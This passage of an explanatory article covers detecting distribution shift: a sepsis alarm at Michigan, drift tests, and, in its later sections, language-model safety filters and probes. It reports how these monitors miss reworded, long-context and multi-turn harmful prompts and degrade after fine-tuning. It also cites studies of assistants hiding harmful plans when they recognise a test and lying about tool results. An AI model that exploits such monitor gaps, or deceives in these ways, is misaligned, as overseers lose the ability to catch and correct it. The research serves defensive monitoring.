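A direct review can catch such omissions earlier. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its AI to match each clause of the original theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. The AI then checks the formal statement for anything the original does not contain. This second pass should catch an extra hypothesis like the one about the area. For programs, Fonseca and colleagues suggest disabling parts of the code at random and checking whether the proof still passes. If it does, the specification may be missing a requirement. Their tool needed an average of 18 attempts to expose IronFleet's missing requirement through one function, and about 8,000 through another.

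Even when the formal statement is right, its proof may not support the written argument that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a chatbot that was given a wrong proof based on the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write this proof in Lean, the chatbot instead returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check of that proof therefore gave no evidence that the original was valid.

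Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. This difference does not affect the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere still has to check the written proof.

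## A hospital sepsis alarm after the patients changed

A medical prediction model can become less accurate when a hospital's patients change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

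In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe this as an extreme case of *distribution shift*, a change in the statistics of the data a model receives. They write that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection could now easily come from the virus. The software kept running normally until the hospital's committee for clinical AI withdrew it.

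### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts, at most one per patient per day, in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They lined up the weeks by the hospitals' first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
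|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, when nurses reported too many of them. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It rose above that range one week after the first case, even though the number of alerts had fallen slightly as the hospitals emptied. A chart of the share could have shown the change about two weeks before the pause. A single hospital's chart would have been less clear, because one hospital has fewer patients than the 24 combined.

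The counts confirm the nurses' reports, but the study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and even a perfect alarm would have sounded for a larger share of them.

### Weak before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a recall of 33%. It alerted on 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (about 12%) involved sepsis. It also alerted on 17% of all stays without sepsis. It identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in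 time.

The study also reports an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported much better figures. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, but doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of this input among the possible reasons for the model's poor results.

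A model that never worked well at a hospital needs a different check from one that worked and then lapsed. A trial on the hospital's own patients can reveal that a model is weak before anyone relies on its alerts. Monitoring for change cannot reveal this, because it compares the model with its own past, and a steadily poor model looks stable. At Michigan, the evidence that the model was weak is much stronger than the evidence that it lapsed, because it comes from tens of thousands of hospital stays with known outcomes, while the evidence of a lapse comes from alert counts and clinical judgement.

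Models can also get worse slowly, with no event like a pandemic to draw attention. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) describes a sepsis model for intensive care trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its early years, the model would miss one more of those 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

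### Three kinds of shift

Let X be a patient's data, such as temperature and blood pressure, and Y the outcome, sepsis or no sepsis. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift by what changes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes, but patients with the same data have the same risk as before. For example, a city hospital might take over rural clinics with older patients. A model can stay accurate through such a shift if it learned the risks of older patients correctly.

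In *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it. If sepsis had become twice as common at Michigan while the model's recall and false alarm rate stayed at 33% and 17%, the alerts would have become more useful. The share of alerts that were right would have risen from 12% to about 23%, and the model would have alerted on about 19% of stays instead of 18%.

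In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), changes. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a fever each month, and a simple model alerts on all 200. In one month, 100 of the 200 have bacterial sepsis. In a later month only 20 do, and the other 180 have a virus that produces the same readings. The number of alerts stays the same, but the share that are correct falls from 50% to 10%.

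This change can be detected only from the outcomes, because the distribution of the inputs is the same in both months. A test that uses only the inputs is as likely to raise an alarm before the change as after it, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. More patients or a better algorithm would not help. The model's scores would not help either, because the model calculates them from the same inputs.

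Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can change both how common a disease is and which symptoms it causes. At Michigan, the inputs changed and so did what they indicated about sepsis, so a test without outcome data could have shown that the patients were different but not whether the predictions had become worse.

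### Comparing old patients with new ones

A *two-sample test* compares a reference sample, such as last year's patients, with a current one, such as this month's. It measures how different they are and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare a single variable, such as temperature, between two groups. For every temperature, it calculates the share of each group at or below that temperature, then measures the difference between the groups as the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of last year's patients were at or below 37.5°C but only 65% of this month's are, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points.

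Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how variables combine. Fever and low blood pressure might be as common as before but now occur in the same patients. A *kernel test* compares whole patient records instead. It gives each pair of records x and y a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. It then calculates

(average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

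If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To estimate how far from zero the result could be by chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the patients between the two groups and recalculates it.

Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of each group, and test it on the rest. If the test set has equal numbers of old and new records and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. If it does significantly better, the patients have changed, and the records it classifies with the most confidence show how they changed.

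Each extra test can raise another false alarm. With 20 independent variables and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the rate for each variable to 0.25%. Repeating a test over time also makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that ran one uncorrected test on new patients every week, at the same 5% rate, would have a 93% chance of a false alarm within a year.

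Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published an early comparison of these methods, *Failing Loudly*. They altered standard collections of small images by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing examples of one class, and tried to detect the changes from samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The best method overall ran a separate one-variable test on each output of the image classifier already in use, much as a hospital might track its model's scores. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21% from 100 images but 67% from 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54% of the small shifts, though it detected all of the large ones.

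The tests also detected a difference that nobody had introduced. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The difference was real but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues proposed separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by having people label the most unusual new examples and checking the model's answers against those labels. This still requires some labeling, but far less than checking every example.

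### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a model normally alerts on 5% of patients, and a change in the patients raises the true rate to 7%. The hospital raises an alarm if the observed rate is more than three standard deviations above normal. Among n patients, chance makes the observed rate vary around 5% with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95/n). The alarm limit is therefore

0.05 + 3√(0.0475/n).

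The limit falls to 7% when 3√(0.0475/n) = 0.02, which gives n ≈ 1,070 patients. At that point, the observed rate is about as likely to be below 7% as above it, so the hospital has about a 50% chance of detecting the change. A 90% chance requires about 2,400 patients. At 50 admissions a day, the hospital would take about three weeks to admit 1,070 patients and seven weeks to admit 2,400.

Larger shifts are much easier to detect. For a jump from 9% to 21%, like the one in the 24 hospitals, the limit falls to the new rate after about 50 patients. A lower limit would detect the smaller shift sooner but cause more false alarms. With the limit at three standard deviations, the observed rate exceeds it by chance in about one check in 740, so a hospital that checks 20 models every week can expect one or two false alarms a year.

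These figures assume that each patient is an independent draw from the same population, which is often untrue of hospital data. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 13.6% of a newer Epic model's scores from a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with at most 2.9% of later scores. A hospital that began to treat more short-stay patients would therefore have a higher alert rate even if the model's accuracy had not changed.

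### Alarms only for harmful changes

If outcomes are available, a monitor can track the model's errors directly and ignore harmless changes in the patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that does this and that a hospital can check as often as it likes. From the reference data, the test calculates an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. As new outcomes arrive, it calculates a lower bound L on the current error rate and raises an alarm when

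L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase the hospital is willing to tolerate. The lower bounds are wide enough to be valid at every moment together, with a chosen probability. As a result, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set figure such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

One experiment gave a network trained on clean handwritten digits several kinds of altered images. Moving the digits sideways or up and down was the only change that consistently reduced the network's accuracy, though it looks like the mildest to a person. The test raised an alarm for this change and mostly raised none for the others.

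When the data may keep changing, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 300 days and then a 30% error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 100 days to reach the 15% limit, even if the hospital measures every error perfectly. Starting a new test at every time step solves this, but then false alarms eventually occur, and the method guarantees only a minimum average time before the first one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when the change does more harm.

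The remaining difficulty is that finding out true outcomes may require a doctor to read each patient's file. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with many guessed by a second model. Suppose the guesses imply that the alarm's error rate is 8% among 10,000 patients. Doctors then determine the true outcomes for 200 of this month's patients. In that group, the guesses imply an error rate of 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate from the guesses is 5 points too low, so adding 5 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13% for all the patients.

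The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the second model's predictions are poor, although the alarm may then come later. But the 200 patients must be a random sample of current patients. If doctors review only patients who had an alert, for example, the correction does not account for the patients the model missed. Zhang and colleagues note that methods that use no true outcomes need assumptions about the model's reliability that are hard to verify, as in the example of the two months with identical fevers.

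### Recognising a single unfamiliar case

A hospital might prefer to identify each unfamiliar patient on arrival instead of waiting for a change in the averages. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The detector learns only from familiar examples, then must accept familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector can learn to do this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended their results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data it might face.

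They proved that this is impossible if every combination is allowed, because the two kinds of data can overlap. Suppose a familiar disease and a new one can produce identical readings. A detector that accepts those readings misses patients with the new disease, and one that rejects them raises false alarms. The better choice depends on how common the new disease is, which the training examples don't show.

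Even if familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap, the task is not learnable, under mild conditions, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors have limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks do. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which it is learnable. If the familiar data can come from only a finite number of known distributions, and the inputs are bounded, the requirement is that a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it.

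Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved one of the earlier work's conjectures and found another way to make the task possible. They assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance apart. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as it collects more examples. This assumption might suit a skin-cancer model that someone gives a photograph of a car, but it does not suit a feverish patient with a new virus, whose readings may be the same as those of a patient with bacterial sepsis.

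### Who checks hospital models, and how often

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be wrong for another. According to Epic, 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one.

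*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) reports interviews with people who work with medical AI in the US. Most of their institutions used improvised methods to monitor models after introducing them. An informatics chief at a large medical centre recalled that five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that the first rule was to check each model at least once a year. With a yearly check, a change like the one in March 2020 could go unnoticed for months. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) similarly reports that monitoring in radiology often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

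Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital committee track a model's accuracy and any changes to equipment, software or record-keeping that affect its inputs, and that doctors and nurses report predictions that no longer match their own judgement. Michigan's nurses did this in 2020, and their reports led to the pause within weeks. But staff notice excess alerts more easily than missed patients, because a missed patient produces no alert for them to question.

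A committee can measure a model's accuracy only once the outcomes are known. For sepsis, this usually takes days. A common definition requires both failing organs and a suspected infection. Researchers identify the suspected infection from records of laboratory cultures and at least two doses of antibiotics. For a model that predicts survival over 30 days, measuring accuracy takes at least a month. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests also tracking how well such a model predicts survival over five days, as an early warning.

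The recorded outcomes can be misleading too. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and the model look more accurate. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, so this effect was probably small in their study. Alerts can also make the model look less accurate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that doctors may prevent the predicted harm by acting on a correct warning, which then counts as a false alarm. In a pandemic, the definition of sepsis can become less reliable, because a COVID-19 patient with failing organs who receives antibiotics as a precaution would count as a sepsis case even without a bacterial infection.

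Regulators did not close these gaps for Epic's first model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that the model did not need US Food and Drug Administration review before hospitals used it, and that no formal system tracked its safety or performance across hospitals. The UK requires monitoring of medical AI devices after deployment, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that reports of harm are probably not enough, because people seldom file them for medical devices.

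That paper considers AI that would clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Using it this way would also end the usual audits of disagreements between radiologists. The paper suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the AI has cleared. If they re-read 600 and found no missed abnormalities, the hospital could be 95% confident that the AI was wrong about fewer than 0.5% of the images it cleared during that period.

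## Filters and probes that screen language models

Companies that offer language models to the public screen users' prompts, because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. The screening software is a classifier, so it can become less accurate when its inputs change. A hospital can eventually check a sepsis model against patient records, but checking a prompt classifier requires someone to label prompts by hand. Leong (2026) warns in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a company that labels prompts only periodically may discover a fall in accuracy days or weeks late.

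### Guard models and probes

A *guard model*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate language model that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it harmful or harmless. Checking every request with a guard model as capable as the model it screens could double the cost (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

A *probe* is much cheaper because it reuses the screened model's own calculations. The model turns each *token* (a word or part of a word) into thousands of numbers, called *activations*, and the probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest version is a linear probe, which Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write in essence as

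s = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled prompts. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means 95%.

Both filters assume that new inputs resemble their training data. A probe also assumes that the screened model still produces the same activations for the same text. A guard model doesn't, because it takes only the text as input.

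### Harmful requests in unfamiliar words

Latent Guard is a filter that works much like a probe. It averages the activations for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, then flags a new prompt if its activations are closer to the harmful average. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 monitors that read activations, including versions of Latent Guard, on 15 openly available models. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier that counts the words and word pairs in a prompt and gives rare ones more weight.

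On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, the activation readers had an AUC of at least 0.998 and the word counter 0.96 to 0.98. The researchers then tested them on 2,248 requests whose wording suggested the wrong classification. Some harmful requests used slang or gave a respectable justification, some harmless ones contained alarming words, and some of each were wrapped in the kind of text people use to trick models. Latent Guard's median AUC fell to 0.62. The word counter scored 0.75 and beat the original Latent Guard on every model. The word counter had 20 times as many training examples, but giving Latent Guard that many raised its AUC only to 0.65.

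Ordinary probes did better, at 0.81. Similar classifiers that used a separate small model's summary of the text did about as well, so access to the screened model's activations helped little overall. It did help with persuasive justifications, where a linear probe trained on 4,000 examples was clearly ahead. Comparing the filters only on familiar prompts would have revealed almost none of these differences.

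### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect prompts asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They avoided training on very long prompts because the activations for up to a million tokens take so much memory. One existing design, which averages the scores of all tokens with learned weights, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks placed among large amounts of harmless code.

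Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can make it miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request of 50 tokens scores +4 per token and all other text scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is +1.5, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98, so the same request passes. A linear probe that used a plain average missed 99% of the long attacks.

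The team's selected probe calculates a weighted average for every ten-token stretch and uses the highest, which would be +4 at either length. But a long prompt has many more places where harmless text can score highly by chance. A design that used the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. Training the older design on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

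The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard model, missed 14%. Google also tested a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the cascade had a lower estimated error than either filter alone, though the error margins were wide. Google's findings informed the probes it now runs in its public Gemini products. Oldfield and colleagues build a cascade into the probe itself, which calculates extra terms only when its first result is uncertain.

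### When the model underneath a probe changes

Updating a language model can change its activations even for identical text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this *embedding drift* to test a classifier that detects toxic online comments from a model's activations. They randomly altered the activations without changing the classifier. Its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes.

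This happens because a linear probe's confidence depends only on how far its score is from zero. If a toxic comment scores 3, the probe labels it toxic with 95% confidence. If the drift subtracts 6, the score becomes −3, and the probe labels the comment harmless with 95% confidence. Random changes raise some scores and lower others, so the average distance from zero can stay about the same while the signs no longer match the correct labels. A company that tracked average confidence would see little sign of the failure.

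The simulated drift that breaks the classifier may be much larger than the rotation of about 1° that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula for random noise changes each of the 896 numbers in a vector of length 1 by about 0.02. Together these changes have a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which rotates the vector by about 31°. The researchers also acknowledge that real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

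Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how real updates to two fairly small models affected probes for four purposes, including detecting harmful prompts and personal information. *Quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of 840 tests. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on new examples, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. About one test in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, possibly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handle it.

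The activations usually still contained the information that the old probes had used. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair method needed no labels. It ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, learned to convert the new activations into the old ones, and applied the old probe to the converted activations. This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, counting a case as repaired if the probe regained at least half of its lost AUC or returned to an AUC above 0.70.

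Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because the two models may have different numbers of activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) solves this by describing each input by its angles to several hundred reference examples, called *anchors*. If two models organise text in similar ways, an input close to an anchor in one model will also be close to it in the other. The same probe can then use the angles from either model.

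On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUC above chance. For example, if a probe trained on the new model would reach 0.90, a transferred one would reach about 0.84. But some transfers failed. Transferred probes that predict whether a model will solve a maths problem had an AUC of only 0.52, close to chance, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.79, so the information was present in the model. A developer would need some labelled examples from the new model to discover such a failure.

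### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A company can combine a guard model with an out-of-distribution detector, like those that might identify unfamiliar patients in a hospital.

One such detector calculates the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

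Here x is the list of activations and μ is its average over safe training conversations. The matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.

Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in Euclidean distance. But D is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because the training data rarely contain a high value with a low one.

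Another detector uses *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the n tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

If every token in a text has a probability of 1/2, the text's perplexity is 2. If five tokens in a hundred have a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity rises only to 2.7, so averaging can hide a short strange passage.

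Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether these detectors help a guard model catch new kinds of misbehaviour. Existing guard models may already have seen almost any example, so the researchers trained their own and left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. They set every threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. In another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with a detector did at least as well as a 32-billion-parameter one without.

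Recall rose from 37% to 51% for replies in which the assistant recognises a test and hides a harmful long-term plan, but it stayed below 3% for insecure code and for lies about the use of software tools, such as claiming that a failed command succeeded. Such a lie takes only a few words, so it barely affects the average perplexity.

### Conformal prediction and its weights

Leong monitored four text classifiers by using a two-sample test to compare their latest 100 or 200 scores with earlier ones. In 800 simulated runs, the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful at a known point. In 87% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. Like the extra sepsis alerts, these alarms do not show that a classifier has become less accurate.

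After an alarm, Leong's system uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible labels. Suppose a company has 99 labelled prompts that it did not use to train its classifier. It scores each prompt by subtracting the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from 1, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It takes the 90th lowest score, say 0.6, as the limit. For a new prompt, it scores each possible label the same way and keeps those that score at most 0.6. If the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7, that label scores 0.3 and stays, while "harmless" scores 0.7 and drops out. If each label has a probability of 0.5, both stay, and the company can ask a person to decide.

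The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is. This share is called *coverage*. The proof assumes that the old and new prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 prompts is equally likely. The new prompt's number is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If users start sending harder prompts, the assumption is false and coverage can fall.

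Weighting old examples can correct for covariate shift, in which only the mix of prompts changes. If one type of prompt has become three times as common, the company counts each old example of it three times when setting the limit. Leong estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones.

Weighting worked best for a small classifier based on a model called DeBERTa. Its coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts had fallen from 91% to 39.5%, and weighting raised it to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, weighting added at most 1.5 percentage points on the same prompts. These three described each prompt with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and because there were only 300 old prompts, the second classifier could use those numbers to separate old from new perfectly. Every old prompt therefore received the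 same minimum weight, which left the limit almost unchanged.

Reducing the description to 32 numbers solved this for a collection of public jailbreak prompts, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights became equal again. Leong did not test the reduction on other kinds of prompts. All the old prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the theory's guarantee did not apply, and the method might recover less coverage on other data.

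### Detectors also have a domain of validity

Leong's score monitor had a false alarm rate of 4.3% on prompts like its reference data and 23.4% on a broader mixture of harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The guard model that Feng and colleagues trained flagged no harmless conversations translated into Swahili on its own, but flagged 98.4% of them with a Mahalanobis detector added. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without lowering average recall, but someone first has to notice that the flagged conversations are harmless.

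Detectors can also miss unfamiliar text. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports tests with a small language model and five types of text from outside its training data. The AUC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.98 for tweets to 0.35 for posts from the forum 4chan. A value below 0.5 means the new text usually scored as more familiar than the training text. Perplexity did better on the 4chan posts, at 0.65, but was no better than guessing on a collection of reports.

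A company could add a second detector to check the first, but the second would have assumptions of its own. For some assumptions, a simple record can replace further detectors. Developers who record when they fine-tune a model know without a statistical test that its activations may have changed. Duan recommends rechecking the probes after every such update.

Companies have no comparable record of changes in what users write, so to estimate a filter's recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, a company needs people to label a random sample of current prompts. But if only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains only about ten harmful prompts, too few for a good estimate.

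### Monitors with independent errors

A second monitor helps most if it fails on different inputs from the first. If a filter and a second monitor each miss 20% of harmful prompts and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. However, independent errors also produce more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts together flag nearly 2% if their errors are independent, but only 1% if they make the same errors.

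Similar filters tend to share their errors. Feng and colleagues combined five guard models trained on the same data, but the models' scores were so similar that the group's recall was 37.1%, slightly below a single model's. The Mahalanobis and perplexity detectors measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, rather than how harmful. Adding them to a single guard model caught, on balance, about a ninth of the conversations it had missed.

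A probe may also share errors with the model it screens. Mishra and colleagues compared methods that read a model's activations with the models' own refusals, at thresholds where both flagged equally many harmless prompts. The models refused 32% of the reworded harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% using activations from the end of the user's request, and 44% using activations from just before the reply.

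Just before the reply, the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A reader that depended only on the prompt would give both models the same score, but the scores tended to follow whether each model refused. This was true of every reader that clearly outperformed the refusals. Such a reader can catch requests that the model almost refused, but it tends to pass those the model readily answers. It can also repeat the model's false alarms, as when Gemma 3 12B refused a harmless request for synonyms for "murder" in an essay and Latent Guard flagged the same request.

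Llama Guard 3, whose scores do not depend on the screened model, caught 39.5%. But separately trained filters still make correlated errors, because some prompts are hard for all of them. The test set included 750 harmful requests that gave a respectable justification, such as one that asked for ways to forge invoices and claimed to be about preventing fraud. For each of the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely, between 366 and 568 of these requests got past the model itself, both versions of Latent Guard, and Llama Guard 3.

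## Reward models pushed beyond the outputs they were trained on

A *reward model* scores a language model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to select its best answer. Both uses involve searching for outputs with high scores, some of which are good and some of which the reward model overrates. Searching harder finds more of both, and also moves away from the kind of output in the reward model's training data. The way developers use a reward model therefore changes its inputs, whereas a prompt filter's inputs change when users write different things.

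### How comparisons become scores

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one. The *Bradley–Terry formula* connects these choices to scores. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person prefers a is

1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. Training reduces the average of −ln P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. For a single comparison, −ln P is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. After training, the reward model can score any answer, including those unlike the ones people compared.

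Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe two common uses of reward models. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, training changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average then has an expected quality only 2 points above average, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. With errors of this kind, a higher score still means a better answer on average. But quality can fall when the search for high scores reaches outputs unlike the training data. If the longer answer was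 better in every training comparison, the reward model may keep adding points for length after extra length has stopped helping. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

### A large model in place of people

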